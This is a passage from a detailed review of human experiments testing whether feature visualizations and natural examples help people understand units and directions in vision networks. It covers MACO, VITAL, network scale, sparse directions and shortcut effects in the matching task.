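People without references chose correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials. People shown synthetic images did so in 67 ± 4% of trials according to the main text, or 68 ± 4% according to the abstract. Those given the other three kinds of references scored 66% to 67%. Every group with references did significantly better than the group without, but the groups with references did not differ significantly from one another.

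Synthetic images removed between a sixth and a fifth of the errors that people made without references. This benefit is real but small, and photographs helped about as much. Combining the two gave no noticeable further benefit. Blurred photographs that left only the most important patch clear were no better either. The study found no evidence that synthetic images convey causes better than photographs, but it did not show that they have no advantage.

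Why did people do better than chance without any references? Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how someone would score by following a simple rule that ignores the unit entirely:

| Choose the copy in which the square… | Correct |
|---|---|
| lies further from the centre | below 63% |
| hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
| covers an area with less contrast | 63% |
| covers an area that people are less likely to look at | below 63% |

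For the main-object rule, three of the researchers labelled every trial themselves. They could not settle on a main object in 58 of the 180 trials, and the calculation used random choices for those trials. For the contrast rule, a program measured how much the covered pixels varied, so a patch of blue sky counted as low in contrast. For the last rule, a model that predicts where people look in a photograph estimated how much attention each covered area would attract.

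The best of these rules came within about four percentage points of the people who saw visualisations. The paper also mentions that the rule about the main object reaches 70 ± 2% if the three researchers' majority vote is used for each trial, instead of the average of their separate scores. That is higher than the average participant in any condition. The comparison is a little unfair, because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, while the participants' scores are averages of individuals. Still, someone could do well in this task by knowing that networks tend to respond to the main object, without learning anything about the particular unit.

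Participants' individual choices fit this pattern only loosely. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same copy, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The highest value was only 0.40. Of the simple rules the researchers compared, participants agreed most with the one about where people look and least with the one about the centre. The researchers left out the rule about the main object because so many trials had no clear answer. People given synthetic references agreed with each other less than people given unmodified photographs. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so notice the same things in them.

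Careless participants are unlikely to explain the five similar scores. The two first authors did the whole task themselves under all five conditions. They fully understood it and had seen the same photographs several times, yet they scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Workers spent about four to nine seconds on a trial, and longer when they had references to study. The strongest evidence is from the online version of the matching task, which used the same crowdsourcing site. Scores there differed by 19 percentage points between natural and synthetic references, so workers could use better references when doing so improved their scores.

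As with matching, performance depended heavily on the unit. People did well on one unit that apparently responded to a combination of yellow and black, which was easy to see in both the references and the photographs. They did worse than chance on another, whose references had no recognisable theme. On most units, people scored close to chance or only just above it, whichever references they saw. Scores also tended to rise with the relative activation difference, which varied widely. When the two squares had nearly the same effect on the unit, even a good understanding of the unit might not have been enough to detect the difference.

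### How far the results reach

The occlusion task tests the claim about causes, but only coarsely. The squares measured 90 × 90 pixels on images about 224 pixels wide, so each covered roughly 16% of the photograph. A square that size can easily hide both a dog's eyes and its muzzle, and then people who think the unit responds to eyes will make the same choice as people who think it responds to faces. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely a square can cover the relevant part of the image, and they propose more complex changes for future studies.

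Smaller squares would solve only part of this problem, because covering a region removes everything in it. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that might respond to clouds or to fluffiness. A square over a cloud hides both, so no choice of squares on that photograph can show whether a participant knows which one matters. Testing this would require changing the texture while keeping the shape, or using a photograph of something fluffy that isn't a cloud. The experiment is therefore good evidence against visualisations giving people a broad advantage in locating the parts of a photograph that drive a unit, but weaker evidence about whether they help people distinguish properties that occupy the same place.

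A grey or brown square might also make a photograph so unnatural that the network reacts to the square itself. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each square the average colour of the pixels it covered, and compared the network's five most likely labels before and after. At least one label appeared in both sets for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the network responded to the covered photographs much as it had to the originals, although a unit in an early layer could respond to the edges of a square without changing the labels.

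Both experiments used photographs that activate units exceptionally strongly. The occlusion task used the 20 most strongly activating photographs for each unit out of almost 600,000. In the matching task, the alternative was always a photograph from the other end of the ranking. It should be harder to predict which of two middling photographs activates a unit more. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper limit on how helpful the images can be, and warned that the results might not carry over to less extreme photographs. They planned to test photographs with more similar activations. Because the scores are meant as an upper limit, the choice of photographs casts more doubt on the 82% and 92% than on the modest results of the occlusion task, where the benefit was small even with favourable photographs.

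InceptionV1 may also have been a favourable choice. Borowski and colleagues note that other researchers consider it very interpretable, although one study found deeper networks more interpretable. *Don't trust your eyes* adds a theoretical reason not to generalise from the units that people predicted well. According to its analysis, for any unit whose behaviour a viewer predicts correctly from its visualisation, there is another possible function of the same general type that the viewer would get wrong. The paper presents this as compatible with the experiments, since people can be right about particular units in a particular network, but their success doesn't guarantee that they will be right about another network.

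The synthetic images all came from one method, with the same published settings for every layer. Borowski and colleagues suspect that this made some of them worse than necessary. They had expected synthetic images to work especially well in early layers, where units respond to simple patterns, but found no such trend. One early unit, for example, seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The photographs made this surprisingly clear, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers blame the untuned settings and the term that pushes the nine images to differ from one another. They left open whether other methods would do better.

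## Does the result change with newer methods, newer networks or other kinds of unit?

Natural examples helped people more than synthetic images in every network where researchers compared the two at scale. Synthetic images made with newer methods help people more than those made with the 2017 method, but the studies of these methods had no group that worked from photographs alone, so they don't show whether the newer images help as much as natural examples. People also find it easier to see what activates a direction in a layer than what activates a single neuron. However, scores fall sharply when the photographs in the task are slightly less extreme.

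### MACO: limiting the fine detail

The 2017 method often produces unreadable images for deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues attribute this to excessive fine detail and propose MACO as a remedy.

Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole image to patterns that alternate with every pixel. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). For example, the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 is an average of 0.5 plus a slow wave that completes one cycle over the four pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same average, but its wave is the fastest possible.

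The 2017 method adjusts magnitudes and phases together and boosts the slow waves. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for every ImageNet class in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate. On average, the fast waves in these images were much stronger than in photographs. Images from the older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this excess. The researchers suspect that the boost stops working in very deep networks.

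MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))

Here r holds the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, φ holds the phases, F⁻¹ adds up the waves to form an image, and a is the unit's activation. If photographs in the four-pixel example contained only the slow wave, changing its phase could turn 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 0, 0, but never into stripes. Fixing the magnitudes restricts full-size images less, because they contain many waves and people recognise objects mainly by how the phases of those waves line up.

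MACO has no penalty term, so researchers no longer need to choose λ. They still choose how to randomly crop the image and how much noise to add during the search. MACO can also produce a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that hardly affected the activation during the search.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on people by adapting the occlusion task from 2021, in which participants choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. They used 19 units from the last layer of each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), so each participant completed 57 trials. Each unit stands for one class, such as broccoli or cowboy boots. One group saw four visualisations per unit made with the 2017 method. Two groups saw four made with MACO, one with the mask and one without, and a control group saw no visualisations.

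A pilot with 42 people showed that the original version of the task was too easy for such units. The square that left the activation highest was often on the background, and people chose correctly in 83% of trials without seeing any visualisation. In the main study, the researchers therefore placed this square on a different object or on another part of the same object. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance.

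The paper's statistical analysis compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

| Comparison | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no visualisation | 2.5 times as high |
| MACO with mask, against no visualisation | 2.0 times as high |
| MACO without mask, against the 2017 method | 1.9 times as high |
| MACO with mask, against the 2017 method | 1.5 times as high |
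| 2017 method, against no visualisation | 1.3 times as high (not significant) |

(The last ratio follows from the others.) For someone who gets 60% right without help, the odds of a correct answer are 1.5. Multiplying them by 2.5 gives 3.75, or about 79% right. This is a much larger benefit than any display produced in the 2021 experiment. The mask made no significant difference.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the 2017 method does not, but the second claim is too strong. In the 2021 experiment, synthetic images raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.35. Fel and colleagues' estimate for the 2017 method is 1.3, so the two experiments agree quite well, although only the earlier one found a significant benefit. The new analysis pools the three networks and assumes that each kind of image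 helps equally with all of them. A version without this assumption fitted the data almost exactly as well, so the study provides little evidence about whether MACO's advantage is larger in deeper networks. Participants did worst on the vision transformer overall.

The choice of units matters more, because the experiment used units in the last layer, which have known meanings. A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation only has to look for broccoli in the photograph. The experiment is good evidence that MACO makes classes easier to recognise, but it included no units from hidden layers, where people need visualisations to find out what a unit responds to.

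### VITAL: imitating real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) go further and search for an image whose activations in the layers before the unit resemble those of real images, instead of one that maximises the unit's activation. For a class, the real images are 50 random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

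"Like" here means that a channel contains the same mixture of high and low activations, wherever they occur. On a row with one clean edge, the toy filter from the first section outputs 0, 1, 0, 0, which becomes 0, 0, 0, 1 when sorted. If the edge is one pixel further along, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, which sorts to the same list, so there is no penalty. The striped row gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which sorts to 0, 0, 1, 1. This differs from the first sorted list in one place out of four, so the average squared difference is 0.25. The search changes the pixels to reduce the sum of these differences over the channels of several layers. The older methods reward a pattern that repeats across the image, but this method penalises it unless real photographs repeat it too.

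Copying activations can reproduce things the unit doesn't detect. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so an image for a unit that detects beaks would also contain grass. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. They trace the unit's output back through the layers to estimate how much each activation contributed to it, and use that estimate as the score.

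The study with people had 58 participants and three parts:

- They saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image fitted it.
- They saw real images that strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well each synthetic image reflected them.
- They described a synthetic image in a word or short phrase, without knowing the class. A program then measured how close in meaning the description was to the class name.

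VITAL did best in all three parts. The third part is the most convincing, because participants had to work out the class themselves. The median similarity of their descriptions was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion, an earlier method that also imitates statistics of real images but can't visualise hidden units. The second part is close to circular, because VITAL builds its image to resemble what strongly activates the unit, and participants then rated that resemblance.

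The supplement to *VITAL* describes another study, which followed the earlier studies of MACO and the 2017 method. Its 42 participants chose between options, and it used four classes and nine hidden units of ResNet50.

| Method | Correct, classes | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | n/a |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| 2017 method, with MACO's settings | 90% | 87% |

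Scores this high leave little room for differences between methods. The percentages for classes are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case MACO's deficit comes from three wrong answers. The hidden units are a better test, but nine is a small number given how much units varied in the earlier experiments. There was also no group without visualisations, which matters because the pilot for MACO showed that people can sometimes score above 80% from the photographs alone.

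### What comes from the network and what from the prior

A prior is a method's assumption about how images should look. Stronger priors make images easier to recognise, but they also raise Olah and colleagues' worry that what a viewer recognises came from the prior. MACO's prior is fairly weak because it uses the same average magnitudes for every unit. VITAL's prior is much stronger because VITAL starts from photographs chosen for each unit. VITAL needs no separate image generator, but its reference photographs can also bring in outside knowledge.

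An experiment in the supplement shows this happening. The researchers added photographs of other classes to the reference set and checked the results with both ResNet50, the network they were visualising, and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text.

| Unrelated photographs added | ResNet50 assigns the right class | CLIP assigns the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
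| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

ResNet50 and its class units stayed the same, and ResNet50 classified nearly all of the images as the intended class, but the images became much harder for CLIP to recognise. If the same is true for people, how recognisable a VITAL image is depends in good part on which photographs the researchers chose.

The supplement also compares two images for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom. The standard version of VITAL shows a whole mushroom with its stem. When the researchers added relevance scores, the image showed little besides the cap and the colour of the spores, which suggests that the network makes little use of the stem. They acknowledge that the first image is easier for people to interpret but that the second is closer to how the network classifies images. VITAL leaves out relevance scores for classes by default,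 so a viewer would normally see the whole mushroom.

A weaker prior doesn't guarantee a more accurate picture, though. On 90 hidden units of ResNet50, the supplement compares how strongly the units respond to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activate them most. VITAL's images activated the units more than the photographs did in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO and 31% for the 2017 method. So the images from the stronger prior also activated the units more. In MACO's own tests on classes, by contrast, removing the mask, random cropping and noise together made its images look less natural but more than doubled the score for the class.

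Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network has learned to rely on something unnatural, such as a fine regular pattern, an image with the magnitudes of an ordinary photograph may not be able to show it. The prior would then hide the kind of fault that someone might be using the visualisation to find.

An experiment could test what VITAL adds by showing one group its images and another group the patches it started from. If both groups predicted activations equally well, the synthetic image would be at best a compact summary of natural examples. Neither the MACO study nor the two VITAL studies made this comparison, so they provide no evidence against the advantage of natural examples over synthetic ones.

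### Larger and more recent networks

Larger networks might be easier to understand, for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, perhaps because they rely on more similar features. A larger network also has more units, so each unit may be less likely to respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, using the matching task on nine networks.

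| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B (a vision transformer) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (about 1 million images) against Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B (400 million) |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50 against Robust ResNet-50 |

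The researchers picked units at random, choosing a layer first so that layers with many units would not dominate the sample. The task followed the standard version from 2020, with either natural or synthetic references. Each participant did 40 main trials, with feedback, and 30 people saw each unit. They call the share of correct answers for a unit its interpretability score.

Crowd workers gave 133,310 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the checks. The checks excluded workers who failed the practice or very easy trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or picked the same position more than 90% of the time. About 10,600 responses were rejected only because the worker had taken part more than once. Even apart from these, the checks removed a large share of the responses, and the scores describe careful, experienced workers.

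The usual settings for making synthetic images suit GoogLeNet, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best values differ between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. They ran the image search until it settled, for at least 2,500 steps. They then gave variety among the images as much weight as they could while still making each unit as active as its best photograph did. This partly answers the complaint that the earlier experiments used untuned settings. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because the available method relied on so much added noise that it amounted to a random search.

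With natural references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. They scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and somewhat lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. More accurate networks were no easier to understand with natural references, and seemed to be harder with synthetic ones. In all seven networks where participants saw both kinds of reference, they scored higher with natural ones.

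The study's sample was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which the researchers considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could have missed a small benefit of scale. Most of the networks also differ in several ways at once, so a drawback of some newer design might have hidden a benefit of size. But no network came out clearly ahead, which makes it hard to argue that scale alone brings a large gain. The networks are now several years old. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* studies more recent ones, such as DINOv3, by having people click on a feature's location or describe it.

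The clearest improvement came from Robust ResNet-50, which was trained to resist adversarial examples. The small, unnatural changes that mislead an ordinary network affect it less, so gradient ascent has fewer ways to raise the activation with meaningless patterns. People did significantly better with its synthetic images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those from any other network except GoogLeNet. They still did far better with photographs than with Robust ResNet-50's synthetic images.

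Synthetic images also make people's confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are right. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones in almost every network when people saw natural references, but in two networks at most when they saw synthetic ones. People who look at synthetic images therefore have little idea when they have understood a unit, which is a problem in practice because nobody tells them whether they are right.

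Scores varied much more between units in the same network than average scores did between the nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple explanations, that units are easier to understand if they respond to one small area of an image or to few images, but neither predicted the scores. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about 25,000 dollars, so they published the responses they had collected as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, to help others develop automatic measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), for example, uses human accuracy in this task to judge such a measure.

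### Less extreme photographs

Like the result of the 2020 experiment, the score of 80% is an upper limit, because people achieved it on the most favourable photographs in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues used ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 to test how quickly people's scores fall as the photographs become less extreme.

The reference images stayed the same, and only the two photographs in the middle changed. In the medium version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, which means that about 1% of ImageNet's photographs, or around 10,000 out of a million, activate the unit even more. The hard and very hard versions used the 95th and 85th percentiles. The weakly activating photographs came from the matching percentiles at the other end of the ranking.

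Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply in the medium version and kept falling at the harder levels. In the medium version, participants still had to tell a photograph near the top of the ranking from one near the bottom, which should be easy for anyone who knows what the unit responds to. With synthetic references, people were already close to chance in the medium version. The researchers left synthetic references out of the harder versions because scores with them had been fairly low even in the standard task.

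How far a unit's score dropped had little to do with its original score, so a unit that seems easy to understand from the photographs that activate it most strongly may be puzzling a little further down the ranking. This matters for anyone who browses a gallery of top-activating images to pick out units that seem clear.

The harder versions may be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because references from the very top wouldn't prepare anyone for the photographs further down. Separate peaks in a unit's activations would suggest such a split. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 random units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is only partly reassuring, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, not from the two networks in the harder task. A unit could also respond to cats and, somewhat less strongly, to cars without showing two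 peaks, because the activations for each would overlap.

If the objection is right, the task is unfair to the participants, but the result still counts against the displays. Someone who wants to know what a unit does in ordinary use also needs to know about the cars, and pictures taken only from the very top of the ranking would leave them out.

The researchers meant to use the same 80 units at every level, but by mistake only 63 were the same throughout. Accuracy fell just as quickly when they analysed those 63 separately.

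### Directions instead of single neurons

Even the best method can't make the display of a polysemantic neuron look coherent. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin and colleagues tested whether people do better with directions in a layer. To find the directions they used CRAFT, which serves the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder but works by factorising a table of activations:

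A ≈ UW

Each row of A contains one image's activations, each row of W is a direction, and U gives the amount of each direction in each image. All the numbers must be zero or positive, so the method can only build an image's activations by adding directions together.

Suppose that the first of three neurons responds to both cats and cars, the second only to cats and the third only to cars. Two photographs of cats give the activations (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and a photograph of a car gives (3, 0, 3). Each of these is a multiple of one of two directions, (2, 1, 0) for cats and (1, 0, 1) for cars. The first cat is twice the cat direction, the second cat is equal to it, and the car is three times the car direction. Ranking the photographs by the first neuron's activation puts the car between the two cats, whereas ranking them by how much of the cat direction they contain puts both cats first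 and the car last, at zero.

Colin and colleagues started from 80 neurons of ResNet50, mostly the same units as in the 2023 study. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, ran CRAFT on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the matching task on either the neurons or the directions, with 40 trials each. The researchers recruited 560 people in total and varied the task across three experiments:

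- Experiment I (138 people analysed) used the standard task with natural references.
- Experiment II (133 people) made the weakly activating images similar in subject to the strongly activating ones. Otherwise, if one side shows only monkeys and the other shows none, a participant can answer without finding the feature. The researchers matched the images' ImageNet labels where they could, and broader categories where they could not.
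- Experiment III (122 people) combined natural images with synthetic ones.

People did significantly better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. The advantage was larger in deeper layers, where neurons probably mix more complex things. Controlling for the subject of the images didn't significantly change the result, although scores for neurons in the last block of layers dropped markedly in Experiment II. The researchers consider the control only partly successful because they could match only broad categories in many trials.

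This is stronger evidence than ratings of how clear a display looks, and it also agrees with work on language models. According to Colin and colleagues, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which one of the researchers scored 162 features, found directions much easier to interpret than neurons.

However, the comparison doesn't show that people came to understand the neurons. In the example above, someone who sees only the cat direction will do well in the matching task without learning that the neuron also responds to cars. Explaining the neuron would require showing the other directions too, but Colin and colleagues tested only the most common direction for each neuron. The less common ones might be harder to recognise.

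They also measured whether the network uses the directions, by setting a neuron or a direction to zero and recording how far the score for the relevant class fell. Removing a direction lowered the score significantly more than removing a neuron in all but one of the blocks of layers. This may be partly because a direction spans many neurons, so removing it changes more of the layer. Still, the result counters the worry that directions might be patterns that people can recognise but the network hardly uses.

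Because directions have an advantage over individual channels, results from channels alone can't show whether larger networks are easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues tested individual channels, and acknowledge that this assumes networks store features in single units. A larger network might well have directions that are easier to understand, even if its channels are as confusing as GoogLeNet's. Colin and colleagues used only ResNet50, so their experiments can't show whether this is true.

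## Do the tests measure understanding, or can people pass them without it?

People can sometimes choose correctly in the matching task without knowing what a unit responds to, because the display also shows what it doesn't respond to. In one control experiment, researchers replaced the strongly activating reference images with uninformative ones. Participants still chose correctly in 60% of trials for one of the two networks, where guessing gives 50%. Two newer tasks remove this shortcut by asking people to click on part of a photograph or to describe a unit in words. However, a viewer who thinks that a unit responds to dogs' faces when it responds only to their eyes could still do well in either.

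### Ruling out the wrong photograph

If the weakly activating references in a matching trial mostly show monkeys and one of the two photographs in the middle also shows a monkey, the other photograph must be the right answer. A participant can work this out without looking at the strongly activating references.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests how well people can score using this shortcut. The researchers took ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 from the 2023 study of nine networks. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activate a unit, then replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked around 25,000th. These photographs give little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored about 50%.

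| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both scores are significantly above 50%. The significance test treats every trial as independent, but each person contributed 40 trials, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than reported. This matters little for ResNet-50 but could matter for ViT-B/32, whose interval starts just above 50%.

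People are unlikely to have worked out the answer from the two middle photographs alone. In the 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw no references scored close to 50%, although that experiment used a different network. The weakly activating references are therefore the most likely source of the extra correct answers.

Researchers use the score to measure whether people understand what activates a unit. Ruling images out doesn't show that, though it could count as another kind of understanding. Units in many layers can output negative numbers, and Zimmermann and colleagues took their weakly activating images from the negative end of the ranking. If monkeys push a unit far below zero, someone who notices this has learned something true about the unit, but not what activates it.

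The shortcut also casts doubt on the finding that photographs help people more than synthetic images. Weakly activating photographs may be easier to recognise than weakly activating synthetic images, which would make it easier to rule out the wrong answer. The control experiment can't test this because it used only photographs. However, people also did better with photographs when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones. The shortcut therefore can't be the only reason photographs helped more, though it may have widened the gap in the full display.

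### Making the two sides look alike

Another way to deal with the shortcut is to match the weakly activating images to the strongly activating ones by subject, as one of the experiments on neurons and directions did. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), a revised account of those experiments, gives the scores with and without this control.

| ResNet50 | Ordinary weakly activating images | Images matched by subject |
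|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 76.2 ± 1.6% |
| Directions | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |

Scores changed very little, which suggests either that people had rarely used the shortcut or that the matching didn't remove it. The guessing formula gives a rough idea of which is more likely by estimating how far scores would fall without the shortcut. If people who don't understand a neuron still get 60% right by elimination, a score of 78.8% means that they understood it in (0.788 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 47% of trials. Without the shortcut, they would guess in the other 53%, and their score would fall to about 73.5%. It actually fell to 76.2%, about half as far.

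This calculation is only a plausibility check, because it takes the 60% from a different experiment and ignores the uncertainty in all the scores. But it fits with what Colin and colleagues found when they looked through the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly succeeded. The advantage of directions over neurons was at least as large with the control in place, so elimination by subject is unlikely to explain it.

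### Does correcting for the shortcut change the ranking of networks?

The shortcut was worth ten percentage points for ResNet-50 and fewer than four for ViT-B/32, so it could distort comparisons between them. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts what people scored with uninformative references from each model's score, and concludes that the ranking reverses. The last row of the table uses the guessing formula instead, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

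| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of the remaining errors removed | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(The paper gives the second difference as 27, because it rounds the baseline to 53%.)

The formula divides each difference by the room for improvement above the baseline. For ResNet-50 this is 0.23 / 0.4 = 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264 / 0.464 = 56.9%. The ranking no longer reverses, and the two networks are almost tied.

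Subtraction is the worse method here because it favours whichever network has the lower baseline. If people answered every question about both networks correctly, subtraction would still rank ViT-B/32 as easier to understand, because the differences from baseline would be 46.4 points for ViT-B/32 and 40 for ResNet-50.

The data can't support a ranking of the two networks in any case. With the baselines moved to the ends of their intervals, the formula gives between 55% and 59% for both networks. The 83% is also uncertain. Colin and colleagues read it off a figure in the 2023 paper as 83.0 ± 2.0%, and got 78.8% when they repeated the experiment with nearly the same units. These two results for the same network differ by 4.2 points, which is more than the three points between the two networks. Still, the control experiment shows that a small difference in raw scores between networks may reflect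 the shortcut.

A comparison of two networks can also depend on whether people are tested on neurons or directions. Colin and colleagues ran the version with matched subjects on VGG16, an older network. People did about equally well on the neurons of the two networks (76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16), but did better on ResNet50's directions (85.1% against 81.5%). The researchers think this is because ResNet50 spreads its concepts over more neurons, so testing single neurons makes it look harder to understand than it is. By their measure, ResNet50's directions line up less closely with single neurons than VGG16's do.

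### Clicking where a direction responds

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the matching task with two tasks that offer no wrong option to rule out, and tests directions instead of neurons. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers, which produced 3,840 directions for the smallest network and 7,680 for each of the others.

To choose which directions to test, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and kept the three directions that contributed most to the network's classification of it. They left out directions that responded to more than a tenth of all image patches. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Some directions came up for several photographs, so the number of different directions ranged from 545 to 1,305 across networks.

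Participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side:

- a synthetic image of the direction, made with MACO;
- nine photographs that activate the direction strongly;
- a heatmap of each of these photographs, showing where the direction responds.

In the first task, called localizability, participants also saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the direction to respond. The researchers computed a heatmap of the photograph with a method called RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes. They slightly blurred the heatmap and used its value at the clicked pixel as the score.

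These values are hard to compare between directions, because some respond to one small spot and others to half the image. The researchers therefore used ranks. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (m − p) / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

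Suppose the average value lies at the 70th percentile, so m = 0.70. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the average and the bottom, so it scores 0.25. A click on the hottest pixel scores 1.

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the participant clicked on a spot of average heat. Random clicks average 0.5 only if exactly half of the heatmap is below its average heat. In the example, 70% of random clicks land below the average heat and score 0.25 on average, while the other 30% score 0.75 on average, so the overall average is 0.40. The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, claimed that random clicks average 0.5, but the revised version drops the claim.

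The mistake probably doesn't favour the networks that did best. A heatmap with one small hot spot tends to have a high m, because most of its pixels are cooler than average. This lowers the score of random clicks. Networks whose directions respond to small spots therefore have a lower baseline, yet they had the highest scores.

A viewer who thinks a neuron responds to faces, when it responds to eyes, might click on a dog's muzzle. If the blurred heatmap is hottest at the eyes, the muzzle next to them could easily lie at the 95th percentile. With m = 0.70, the click would score 0.92, so the mistake would barely lower the score.

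### Describing a direction in words

In the second task, called semanticity, participants saw the same explanations but no new photograph. They wrote a short description of the direction and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers chose about 300 directions per network for this task, spread evenly over the range of click scores.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. The first, plausibility, measures how well a description fits the pictures. They cut a 96 × 96 pixel square from each of the nine photographs, around the hottest point of the heatmap. They then used CLIP, the network that matches images with text, to turn the squares and the description into lists of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the description's list and those of the nine squares. In practice it ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with pictures of a different direction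 average 0.19.

Comparing descriptions with small squares instead of full photographs favours descriptions that do more than name the main object. One direction responded to the eyes of stingrays. "Stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against full photographs. Against the squares, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290.

Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same direction. A language network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs of descriptions. If three people's descriptions have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the agreement is 0.5.

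The researchers meant the two scores and the confidence rating to complement one another. If people disagree and are unsure, the direction is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but give implausible descriptions, they have probably misread it.

But neither score compares the description with the network under study. The CLIP score measures how well the words fit the same nine photographs the participant has just seen, so a good caption for them will score well even if the direction responds to quite different things further down the ranking. The squares also cover almost a fifth of a photograph, so a square around a dog's eye will often contain much of the face. Participants could then plausibly write "dog faces", and if they all did, agreement would be perfect even if the direction responded only to eyes. The paper acknowledges that CLIP can't provide a ground truth, and explains that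 for most of the networks in the study there is no reliable way to judge whether a description matches a direction.

### Results for six networks

The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered four very easy trials correctly and took a normal amount of time. The models ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from photographs without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from photographs with text.

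| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

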